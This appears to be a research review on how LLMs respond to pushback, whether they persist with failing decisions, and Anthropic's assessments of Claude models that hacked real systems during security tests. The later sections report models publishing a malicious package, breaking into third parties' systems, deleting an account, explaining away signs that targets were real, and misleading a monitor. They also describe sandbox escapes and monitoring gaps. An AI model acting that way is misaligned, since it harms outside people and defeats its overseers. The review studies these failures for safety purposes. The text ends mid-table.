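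An objection can make a model abandon a right answer or fix a wrong one, but many studies of sycophancy count only the abandoned right answers. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model dropped 41.8% of its right answers under pushback and fixed only 12.5% of its wrong ones, while a Llama model dropped 43.1% and fixed 14.0%. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because a model has several wrong answers to move to and only one right one, but pushback clearly did more harm than good.

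*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) tested whether models respond better to a challenge when they can write more. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions and then received the message "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When replies were limited to about 70 words, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With room for nearly 800 words, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. The message contained no evidence, but with more room the model could work through the question again and find its own.

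Whether a challenge helps also depends on how often the model's first answers were right. If a model corrects a share c of its wrong answers and abandons a share k of its right ones, challenging every answer raises accuracy only when the starting accuracy is below c/(c + k). This threshold is about 76% for Qwen3-4B with long replies, and about 23% and 25% for the two models that abandoned over 40% of their right answers.

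This matters for agents because most of their actions may be right. Suppose 95 of an agent's 100 actions are correct and a manager questions all of them. At Qwen3-4B's long-reply rates, the agent would fix about 2 wrong actions and spoil about 13 right ones. The rates may well be better on easier work. On a set of science questions where the same model started at 85.9% accuracy, it abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers and fixed about half of its wrong ones. Even so, questioning every action could make a reliable agent worse.

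Larger models differ in the same way. On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation when challenged. It showed numerical work in 15% of its replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% under most polite objections, and the large majority of those replies ended on the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched answers without recalculating. When a user confidently stated the opposite answer, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. Counting changed answers would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's capitulations.

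However, Sonnet 4.6 was less likely to give up a wrong answer under a challenge when the researchers planted a full calculation with one corrupted step than when they planted the wrong value alone. It still corrected the faulty calculation in 57% and 38% of replies to the two kinds of challenge, while it abandoned a sound calculation in 6% and 4%.

### Separating pressure from evidence

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how models respond to pressure and to evidence. The model first answers a question. The second turn then adds either pressure, in which the user proposes a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure, or evidence, which is a reference note supporting the right answer. The paper calls abandoning a right answer under pressure "unsupported yielding" and correcting a wrong answer when evidence arrives "rational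 updating". The questions covered common misconceptions, obscure facts, claims to verify and multi-step maths problems.

| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after a reference note | Wrong answers corrected after the same content as the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
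| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Both Llama models abandoned right answers when challenged without evidence more often than they corrected wrong answers when shown evidence. The averages combine tasks with very different results. Llama 3.1 abandoned 43.7% of its right answers about misconceptions and 91.2% of those about claims to verify. In the last column, the same content corrected fewer answers when it was presented as the user's opinion than when it was presented as a reference note. This would be odd if the models were mainly agreeing with the user, so the apparent source of the information had some effect on their answers.

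Ma and colleagues then trained each model on pairs of replies, one to prefer and one to avoid. Some pairs trained it to keep right answers under pressure, and others to accept evidence. After Llama 3.1 was trained only to keep right answers, the share of them it abandoned when verifying claims fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected after a reference note also fell, by 53.7 points. Training only on accepting evidence raised corrections on the maths problems by 15.0 points, but it also raised yielding to pressure by 11.7 points. Qwen3, which had resisted pressure best before training, yielded more on all four question sets after the training against yielding.

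Training on both kinds of pairs worked better. The researchers counted improvements in both behaviours in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. On obscure facts, Llama 3.1 gave in 46.9 points less often and corrected its answers 13.5 points more often.

### Whether less caving means more stubbornness

Other attempts to suppress caving have had the same side effect. Shapira and colleagues instructed four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, to resist a user's mistaken beliefs. The instructions mentioned only users, but the models also became less willing to accept answers from sources described as reliable, and this drop was closely correlated with the drop in deference to users. In two small open models, the researchers found 1,000 internal weights that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. This reduced sycophancy and left general abilities mostly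 intact, but the models also accepted fewer valid corrections.

Tests of how models respond to challenges can reward stubbornness. *FIGS* (2026) describes SYCON Bench as having a user push back for five rounds without ever giving a valid reason. A model that would ignore a valid reason can therefore score as well as one that would accept it. Training an agent towards that score could teach it to dismiss valid reasons, such as a message from finance, along with mere pressure, such as a manager's bad mood.

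The trade-off isn't inevitable, as the 9 successes out of 16 show. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a similar contrast. Models trained on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of correct suggestions, while a method that trained the reasoning that leads to the answer resisted false suggestions and accepted 64.8% to 79.6% of correct ones. The simulated user in this test gave the right answer but added "I am not sure", so some of the refusals may have been reasonable. Shapira and colleagues argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, because a bare assertion can happen to be true and good evidence can support a wrong answer.

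Lee found that models' tendencies to abandon right answers and to correct wrong ones separate when replies are long. When Qwen3-4B had to answer without reasoning, Lee could eliminate its caving by altering its internal activity, but corrections also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Lee then trained a simple classifier on that activity to predict which wrong answers a model would correct. The classifier also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon when replies were short, but not when they were long. This suggests that a model that cannot reason before answering has little more than a general readiness to switch, and that reasoning lets it distinguish good reasons for switching from bad ones. However, Lee's models were small, and the work on suppressing caving covers answers to questions, not actions an agent has taken.

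Training for contrition could fail in the opposite direction. If graders reward a model for admitting fault whenever somebody questions it, the model can earn the reward by apologising even when it did nothing wrong. A model can also apologise without changing its answer. In Lee's experiment, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its long replies with a phrase such as "You're right" or "I apologize", yet it abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. An agent with this habit would tell the manager that it had sent the wrong price and then put $480 on the next invoice. Contrition training would need to include challenges to correct work and reward the model for saying that the work was correct.

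### When the agent should hold firm

If the email was right and the challenge brings no new evidence, the agent should stand by the email. When a manager asks "are you sure?" after every email, the question is no evidence about this one, so by Bayes' rule an agent that was 90% sure should remain 90% sure. An objection is evidence of an error only if it is more likely when there is one. If the manager questions half of the emails with a wrong price and a tenth of the correct ones, a question is five times as likely when the price is wrong, and the agent's confidence should fall from 90% to about 64%. That is reason to check the files again, but not to tell customers that $480 was a mistake.

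Giving in to a challenge creates an error when the earlier answer was right, so it isn't the safe or modest choice in that case. High confidence doesn't always stop a model from giving in. Lee found that after a bare challenge, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers it had given with at least 90% confidence, even when it had room for a long reply.

A bare challenge is still a good reason to check again, since Lee's models found many of their own mistakes that way. The agent should change its answer only if the check finds an error. It can also take the objection seriously without conceding it. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) found that common measures of social sycophancy penalise replies for engaging thoughtfully with the other person's view. In the same paper, models first anchored to their own independent judgement became much more receptive without becoming more deferential.

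Suppose a manager says a $480 price looks wrong, but a message from finance confirms it. The agent should reopen the message and both price lists, then quote finance's confirmation and mention that the newer list shows $540 with no sign of approval. It should also ask whether the manager has seen a later decision, which would be new evidence.

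## Whether models persist with a failing decision

An agent that gives up a price when a manager objects only has to change its answer, but giving up a half-finished job means discarding work. Commitment bias can make this harder for people. Psychologists also call it escalation of commitment (unrelated to escalating a question, which means passing it to a human).

Suppose an agent has spent six hours moving customer records into a new billing system with a script that keeps failing. Finishing with that script would take five more hours, while another script would do the whole job in three. The six hours are gone either way, so a cost-benefit rule compares only five with three and favours switching. If the first script needed only two more hours, the rule would favour carrying on. Persistence alone therefore doesn't show escalation. To show escalation, an experimenter has to give the same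 facts to a model that made the original choice and to one that inherited it, and find that the first invests more.

### An investment game with a bad first bet

In 1976, the organisational scholar Barry Staw tested whether people invest more in a failing choice when they made it themselves. His participants acted as executives who invested a company's research money in one of two divisions, saw the results, and then invested again. They put the most into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) adapted the task for o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in April 2025, in four studies with a total of 6,500 trials.

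The first study, with 2,000 trials, follows Staw closely. In half the trials, the model read ten years of financial data and gave $10 million to either Consumer Products or Industrial Products. It learned that five years had passed and that the division it chose had done well or badly. It then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. In the other half, it played a newly hired executive whose predecessor had made the first investment.

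| Who made the first investment | Average given to that division after bad results | Average given to that division after good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The top figure in the middle column is about half a million dollars smaller than the other, whereas escalation would make it larger. The model mostly followed the results, as a cost-benefit rule would if past results are a guide to future ones, and it gave slightly less money to its own failing choice than to somebody else's. That difference is hard to interpret because the prompt also told the responsible model that senior management was watching and that its job depended on sound judgement. This could have made it more cautious and hidden a small bias towards its own choice.

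In the second study, also with 2,000 trials, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone. When the division had done badly and the vice-president wanted to reinvest in it, the model supported the plan in none of 500 trials. This fits a cost-benefit rule, but the other results don't. The model supported moving money out of a failing division in only 12.6% of trials and out of a successful one in 85.8%, and it supported reinvesting in a successful division in 5.6%. Taken literally, these figures mean the model did nearly the opposite of following the returns. But the paper labels all four figures as rates of support for escalation, so it isn't clear what the researchers counted. The model also had no earlier choice of its own to protect, since it was only advising.

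### Peers, hierarchies and a character with a stake

The results changed when two agents deliberated. In 500 trials, all after bad results, the pair exchanged three rounds of messages before investing. They escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2%) when one agent was the vice-president and the other only an assistant, and in 249 of 251 (99.2%) when they were peers who decided jointly. One possible reason is that each agent's message enters the other's context, so repeating an early preference for the old division strengthens it.

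These figures have problems too. Barkett and colleagues report that the average share of the money going to Consumer Products was 0.462 in the hierarchy and 0.992 between peers, which are exactly the same as the escalation rates. They then give an overall average of 0.487, but two groups of nearly equal size with those averages would give about 0.73. In the discussion, they also list this study among those in which the model decided rationally, then a few paragraphs later call the result for peers perhaps the most concerning. No pair of agents inherited the first investment from somebody else, so even if the 99.2% is right, it may reflect how peers reach agreement and have little to do with who made that investment.

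The fourth study, with 2,000 trials, produced escalation with a different scenario. The model played a finance executive who had championed one division for over twenty years and now had to split $50 million between it and a stronger division. The executive's stock options depended on the weaker division, his job and reputation were at risk, and he was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. On average, the model gave the weaker division 68.95% of the money, and in 97.45% of trials it gave at least 60%.

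But in this study, o4-mini had not made the earlier investment itself. It read about a character who had, and whose stock options in the division gave him a selfish reason to keep funding it. The model may simply have allocated money as such a man would. The researchers compared its allocations with an even split, but not with those it would make as an executive with the same troubles and no history with the division. So the study shows that a prompt can push o4-mini towards a failing option, but not that the model's own earlier choice can.

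Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one model and hypothetical money, and didn't measure subtler forms of escalation such as selective use of information. An agent might divide a budget sensibly when a table shows the losses, yet still describe a failing script's errors as minor in its notes.

### Fishing nets and potions

A newer comparison covers more models but leaves out the inherited choice. An appendix to *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) describes a game, first used with people, in which the player fills a net with one kind of animal (crab, octopus or fish). On every turn the game offers different amounts of each, and the player picks one. Picking the same animal again adds to the net, while picking another empties it first. A full net earns a point. The amounts change gradually,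 with occasional sudden jumps, so abandoning a half-full net is often the better choice.

The researchers ran each model 40 times and calculated an indifference point, which is how much better switching has to be before the player is as likely to switch as to stay. An ideal player scores zero. A positive score means staying too long, and a negative one means leaving too soon.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Picked the best alternative when switching |
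|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | too few switches to calculate | fewer than people | too few switches to calculate |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B persisted too long, by about as much as people did. GPT-5 persisted even longer and filled about two fewer nets than people, although it chose almost as well as they did when it switched. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, once in each. Centaur, a model trained to imitate participants in psychology experiments, switched too soon, but it also often failed to name a valid option, so its switching may be mostly noise.

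Qwen's and Gemini's similarity to people may not mean much. Qwen also made worse choices than people after switching, and Molinaro and colleagues think its score reflects generally poor play. The human data were public, so Gemini may have seen them during training. And because all players chose their own animal, the game can't show whether they stuck with a goal because they had chosen it, because they overvalued a half-full net, or because they were repeating their last move.

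The paper's main experiment shows that repetition can have very different causes. On each of 144 turns, players chose one of six potions to brew and then guessed its recipe. People repeated their previous potion 54% of the time and got 40% of their recipes right. GPT-5 repeated its potion 93% of the time and was right 87% of the time, so it had mostly found a recipe that worked and kept using it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also repeated its potion 93% of the time but was right only 7% of the time. Its favourite was always the first potion on the list, which suggests a habit of taking the first option. That habit can't explain its play in the fishing game, where the order changed every turn.

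GPT-5.4 played the potion game by operating the web page, as a person would. It repeated its potion 84% of the time, got 27% of its recipes right, and tended to choose the same potions and ingredients again whether or not they had worked. Of these results, this is the closest to an agent rerunning a failing script. But the model may have repeated its choices simply because it had trouble reading the screen and did not detect that the flask stayed empty.

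### An essay on Putin, with and without a choice

Among these tasks, only Staw's design varied whose decision it was. The GPT-4o experiment by Lehr, Mahzarin Banaji and colleagues similarly varied whether the model had an apparent choice of which essay on Vladimir Putin to write. In this experiment, nothing fails and the model receives no new evidence, so any change in the model's stated view comes from the prompt and the essay.

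In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays in favour of Putin, 50 against him and, as a control, 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. It then rated Putin on four seven-point scales. Ratings were 3.8 standard deviations higher after the favourable essays than after the unfavourable ones, based on the spread within each group. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports a gap of 1.5 points for Putin's leadership and 2 points for his impact on Russia.

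For all of these essays, the model had a nominal choice: the prompt told it that it could write either kind, but that one would be more useful because the researchers already had more of the other. The second study added conditions in which the prompt demanded one kind. It had six groups of 150 conversations each. The ratings below are in standard deviations from the average of all 900 conversations. The spread across all 900 is wider than the spread within each group, so the gaps look smaller than the 3.2 and 4.2 given earlier for the same data.

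| Essay | Average rating, no choice | Average rating, nominal choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The ratings after favourable and hostile essays differ by 1.76 with no choice and by 2.32 with a choice, so about three quarters of the gap appears without any choice.

Offering the model a choice raised its ratings after favourable essays by 0.98 within-group standard deviations but lowered them after hostile essays by only 0.25. The second difference was not statistically significant when Lehr and colleagues used only the model's numerical answers. They attribute the imbalance to a small rise in all ratings when the prompt offered a choice. The control essays support this explanation, because the choice shifted ratings relative to them by nearly the same amount in each direction, 0.29 and 0.27.

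### Whether the essay simply steers the next answer

The simpler explanation is that favourable text in the context makes more favourable text likely. This accounts well for the three quarters of the gap that appears even without a choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may be a second pathway, partly because people in such experiments usually change their attitudes little when they have no choice.

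Steering by the essay's content alone would explain the remaining quarter only if the model wrote more forceful essays when it had a choice. To check, the researchers had Claude 3.5 rate all 600 essays about Putin for quality and for how positive they were. Controlling for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice.

The wording of the prompt might also have influenced GPT-4o. The version that offered a choice was more polite than the order and gave a reason why one kind of essay would help. The instruction for the model to give its "true perceptions" was meant to stop it from echoing the requester's apparent opinion, but could not guarantee that.

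Cummins and colleagues make a broader version of this point in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They argue that everything a model writes depends on its context, so "the context window" can't be a rival to other explanations of why one prompt has a larger effect than another. In three repeats of the first study, they found that the ratings followed the essay regardless of who wrote it. They ran these repeats through the chat website, through OpenAI's programming interface, and with the whole exchange in one message. The repeats independently confirm the steering effect, but they didn't include the comparison between choice and no choice, so they don't explain why a choice made the gap wider.

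The original team also repeated its result with essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, according to Harvard. No independent group appears to have published a replication of the choice comparison. A stronger test would use many paraphrases of both prompts and include essays that the user supplies after the model has "chosen" a side. If the choice still widened the gap with those essays, the model's own writing wouldn't be the cause.

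Self-attribution bias in code mostly disappeared when another model had written the code, but the essay effect did not, so the two experiments may measure different things.

### From laboratory choices to agents with tools

There is little direct evidence on whether a model invests more in a choice because it made that choice, and the results are mixed. When shown the losses, o4-mini invested slightly less in its own failing choice than in one it had not made. GPT-4o's opinion shifted more when it was nominally given a choice, but it had no losses to consider and nothing to invest. Neither model used tools, and newer models have since surpassed both.

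Staw's investment game also makes quitting easier than it is for most agents. The model reads the bad results as figures in its prompt and changes course by typing a different number. An agent with a failing script has to notice the pattern in its logs, estimate how long the rest will take, and perhaps undo six hours of changes. It also reads its own earlier notes, which may describe the script as nearly working. A model could pass the test and still fail at any of these steps.

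The billing job could be a better experiment. One group of agents would do the six hours of work, while another would receive the same files and logs as a handover from a different agent. Both would then learn that the first script needs five more hours and the alternative needs three. If the agents that had done the work stayed with the first script more often, that would be escalation of commitment. If both groups stayed with it equally often, the agents would have a problem with stopping regardless of who made the decision, and handing the job to a new agent wouldn't help.

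A manager can guard against the loss without knowing its cause. The agent can report, at set points, how much work remains on the current approach and how much the best alternative would take from the start. If it reports five hours for the current approach and three for the alternative, the comparison leaves out the six hours already spent, and the manager can check both estimates. Adding a second agent as an equal partner is a less certain safeguard, because in the one study that tried it, the pairs almost always stayed with the failing division.

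## Claude Mythos 5 and the evidence that its test was real

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four real incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The models worked for hours with real tools, and the evidence against what they were doing appeared piece by piece in the tools' output, whereas the investment experiments gave models their losses in a table.

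Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden text, the flag. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left a connection open. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is standard in such tests. Each of the seven runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no messages from a human along the way.

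The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected partners. The model took nearly 1,900 actions. By about action 30 it had reached the real internet, and by about action 70 it had decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It published the package around action 1,400. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them. PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the model was preparing another when its time ran out.

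The assessment finds both biased reasoning and recklessness in this behaviour. Biased reasoning means selectively interpreting evidence to justify the model's own actions, and recklessness means continuing a task even when that could cause harm. A model could be reckless without being biased, for example by correctly estimating a 5% chance of harming somebody and going ahead anyway.

### The same evidence without the history

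Mythos 5 noticed some of the signs that its surroundings were real. At action 81, it wrote that the bot protection on PyPI's registration page "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, but then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When security scanners later installed its package, it described the scanners as scripted actors in the exercise.

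To test whether the model could read this evidence correctly, the researchers showed each tool output on its own to a separate instance of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. These instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model's chain of thought clearly treated the output as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated the output as part of a simulation 72% of the time and ignored the question 27% of the time.

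Some of this gap comes from the method, because the separate instances had to answer a question about every output, while the acting model got credit only for what it wrote unprompted. That can explain the 27% but not the 72%. A better objection is that only the acting model had read in its instructions that there was no internet, so it had a good reason to start out sceptical.

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence the instructions can outweigh. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the instructions leave the model 99% sure it is in a simulation, and that each sign that the internet is real is ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The model should still be 91% sure after one sign, but only about 50% sure after two and 9% after three. The instructions therefore justify discounting the first sign, but not hundreds of them.

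A perfect copy of the internet would produce every one of these signs, so even many of them together can't rule one out. But the model would still have to consider how likely it is that somebody built such a copy for one exercise. It never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real. It also took hundreds of actions to look for a phone number and, briefly, for money, which a capture-the-flag task is unlikely to involve.

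### Asking the model while it worked

The researchers also cut the record off at many points and asked the model at each one whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged the possibility. The share stayed around 60% until action 170 and fell to about 15% by action 250. Around action 870, the system condensed the long record into a summary. The share then dropped to almost zero and was still that low when the package was published.

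After fading, acknowledgement of the risk jumped to about 40% following a second summary, around action 1,690, and then settled near 30%. The model could evidently still recognise the risk once its context had changed. Because acknowledgement fell after one summary and rose after the other, summarising an agent's record is not a reliable way to clear out its earlier conclusions.

Acknowledgement of possible harm also rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not see. That suggests the model was withholding something from its operators, though Anthropic doesn't consider the effect large and found that the wording of a question could change the answers in general. Acknowledgement was 13% right after a dangerous action and 17% after a harmless one, but that difference is too small to show much.

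When the model admitted a small chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it retracted the admission and declared that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. At action 81, for instance, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When challenged on that number, it called it a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%, or less, although the challenge contained no new information about the target. In the question-answering experiments, a bare challenge often made models drop their answers, but here it moved the model's estimate towards an answer that let it continue.

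Anthropic argues that when two such answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of what the model believed. That is a little too strong, because the model reasoned again before its second answer and could have changed its estimate. The direction of the change is better evidence than the contradiction itself.

### Changing the evidence

A model's answers may not show what would change its actions, so the researchers tested this by resampling. They returned to a point in the record, edited what the model had just seen, and ran the model again from there many times. They did this at action 58, when Mythos 5 was still exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the package.

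At action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of reruns, and adding signs of a real system raised that share to about 88%. But it went on to act outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns with or without those signs. In one rerun, the model described the package index as real or a very complete simulation and added "proceeding regardless".

The effect on whether the model acknowledged harm was weaker. Across both points, the model said its actions would or might affect real people or systems in 17% of reruns with added signs of reality, 10% with no change, and 3% with added signs of a simulation. The margins of error for the first two figures overlap.

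When the researchers added a line to a tool's output saying that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead. The possibility that a target was real therefore had little influence on the model, but it mostly held back once it accepted that the target was real.

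That would be a fault even if it made its estimates honestly. If attacking a real company is a hundred times as bad as leaving an exercise unfinished, and there is a 5% chance that the target is real, then carrying on is, on average, about five times as bad as stopping.

Another experiment inserted a message restating which systems were in scope. When this message was the last thing in the record, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns. The rate fell to 55% when one of the model's own turns followed the message, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects it also contributed to the biased reading of evidence. The experiment didn't test whether three turns of unrelated text would have weakened the message just as much. If they would, the cause is distance from the message rather than the model's own activity.

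The researchers also had other models take over the record at action 67. Mythos 5 declined to take the next step in about 23% of its reruns, while each of the other eight models declined in more than half of theirs. This gap may not come from Mythos 5 being attached to a plan that the other models only inherited. The researchers were replaying this record because Mythos 5 had gone ahead at that point, so it would be expected to go ahead often even without such attachment.

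### A model that stopped and a model that assumed permission

The second incident involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its practice target shut down automatically partway through the task. While searching for the target, the model reached the public internet. Unlike Mythos 5, it investigated, running tests and writing at length about the results, and concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the internet. It then broke into a system belonging to an unrelated third party. When it later recognised the name of a real company, it declared the system out of scope and stopped.

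Claude Mythos 5's reading of the evidence was also skewed, though less so. A separate instance judged that 66% of the evidence the acting model found during its tests pointed to a real system. The acting model had classed 31% that way, 38% as signs of a simulation and 24% as ambiguous. When the researchers replayed the tests, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time.

The decision to stop was fortunate, since the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns resampled from the moment it recognised the company. Its chance of stopping over a longer run depends on whether each decision is independent. If each further ten actions carried a separate 5.5% chance, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If whatever kept it going persisted, it might never stop. Inserting a statement that the target was real into the model's reasoning made it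 stop every time.

The lack of an acceptable way to quit also contributed. The researchers changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if it gave a valid reason for thinking the environment had failed. In every rerun, it then quit within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, is consistent with this. That model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abort the task, but a fault in the set-up made the command fail. It then broke into a third party's system.

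When the researchers questioned the internal model about its tests, it admitted at least some bias in every answer and admitted it fully in 60% of them. In 28%, it also changed its conclusion to say that the environment was real. Anthropic contrasts this with Mythos 5, which admitted bias far less often. However, the researchers had already told the model in their question that it was treating one kind of evidence as decisive and explaining the other kind away. Models often give in to a confident challenge, so the admissions would mean more if the model had also rejected the same accusation when its reasoning was sound.

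The internal model also did not always act on the principles it stated. When asked whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real, it answered no 225 times out of 300. In 210 of those cases it continued with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it would do.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. After failing against its practice target, it found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user records and deleted an account. It described the site and its users as real in its chain of thought. When asked follow-up questions during the attack, it said the company was real 89% of the time and said it was authorised to access the system 75% of the time. It was unsure in the remaining answers to both questions.

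These two figures don't contradict each other, because a real company can agree to take part in an exercise. The model most often favoured that explanation, giving it an average probability of 47%, but it also gave an average of 25% to the company having nothing to do with the exercise. When asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded in every answer that its actions were not permitted. It had almost never considered this on its own. When the researchers replayed key moments, the model questioned ownership or permission in its reasoning in 1.5% of reruns.

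Reruns of Opus 4.7 confirmed that permission was the issue. The model touched the company's site in about 69% of unmodified reruns, and in about 67% after the researchers added a registration record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice on the system that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read without changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the user cut the rate to zero. An agent with this fault needs to ask who gave permission, because more proof that the company exists won't help.

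### Whether honest confusion explains the behaviour

On July 30, Anthropic had reported the first three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It called them closer to operational failures and said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents partly to "motivated reasoning". The September assessment withdraws the July explanation and says that the company should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said it believed.

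Some evidence still supports the view that Mythos 5 was honestly confused. The instructions were false. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model may have learned to assume it is in one when in doubt. Mythos 5 stopped its upload when it read a plain statement in a tool's output that the machine was real, and the assessment found no attempt to hide evidence or pursue goals beyond the task. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the incidents more to the supply chain for evaluations than to four independent model failures, since one outside partner had built all four tests. That explains how the models reached the internet, but not why Mythos 5 discounted signs that a separate instance of itself read correctly, or why Opus 4.7 attacked a company that it knew was real.

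Tools for examining a model's internal activity add only a little evidence. One, which turns that activity into written explanations, produced indications that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote that it was simulated. Another detected slightly more activity associated with words of uncertainty. But the first tool can produce false explanations, and Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own. The assessment found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning. The evidence therefore better supports describing the model as biased than as lying, and even the bias may have been partly a reasonable response to false instructions.

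A separate incident makes it harder to believe that Mythos 5 was innocently confused. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave it a capture-the-flag exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In one run, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure the developer who reviewed the code.

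In the replays, warning the model about real harm was much more effective before the attack began than during it. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that when researchers edited the model's notes before the attack to warn that real people could be harmed, the share of reruns in which it attacked fell from 83% to 13%. Once the attack had started, the model stopped on its own in 2% of reruns, and in 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. According to Anthropic, the model's own progress notes had convinced it that its approach was sound.

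AISI's own investigation supports this. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports AISI's finding that Mythos 5 kept attacking after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people outside the test. When asked, the model often acknowledged the risk of harm, then continued. But its reasoning also frequently treated real targets as simulated. In the September experiment, a plain statement of the facts was enough to block the PyPI upload when it came before the model had committed to the plan, but it did much less to stop an attack already in progress.

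Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models, apart from AISI's work on its own incident. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to transcripts and employees so that it can investigate the four incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI speeds up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that assessment as separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

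### A monitor persuaded by the model's reasoning

Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. In one monitor, Claude Opus 4.8 reads records after the fact and flags sabotage or extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because reading Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and the activity permitted. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the user's messages, the tool requests and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

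Fresh-context review therefore doesn't remove bias if the reviewer reads the arguments that the bias produced. But a reviewer that doesn't see the reasoning can miss harm. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had noticed and written down the harm it caused. The monitor flagged nothing when it saw only the messages, tool requests and results. It might be safer to run the review twice, with and without the reasoning, and have a person look at any case where the verdicts differ.

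Other safeguards did better. New monitors built to stop escapes from test environments reliably caught these behaviours. Claude Code's auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions, but only 7% of the internal model's.

### Newer models and the training of Mythos 5

To compare more models, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and had an automated auditor try to draw out bad behaviour. In one simulation, models could solve a capture-the-flag task only by going outside the permitted scope, and the researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. In another, models could finish coding tasks only by escaping a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them.

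| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
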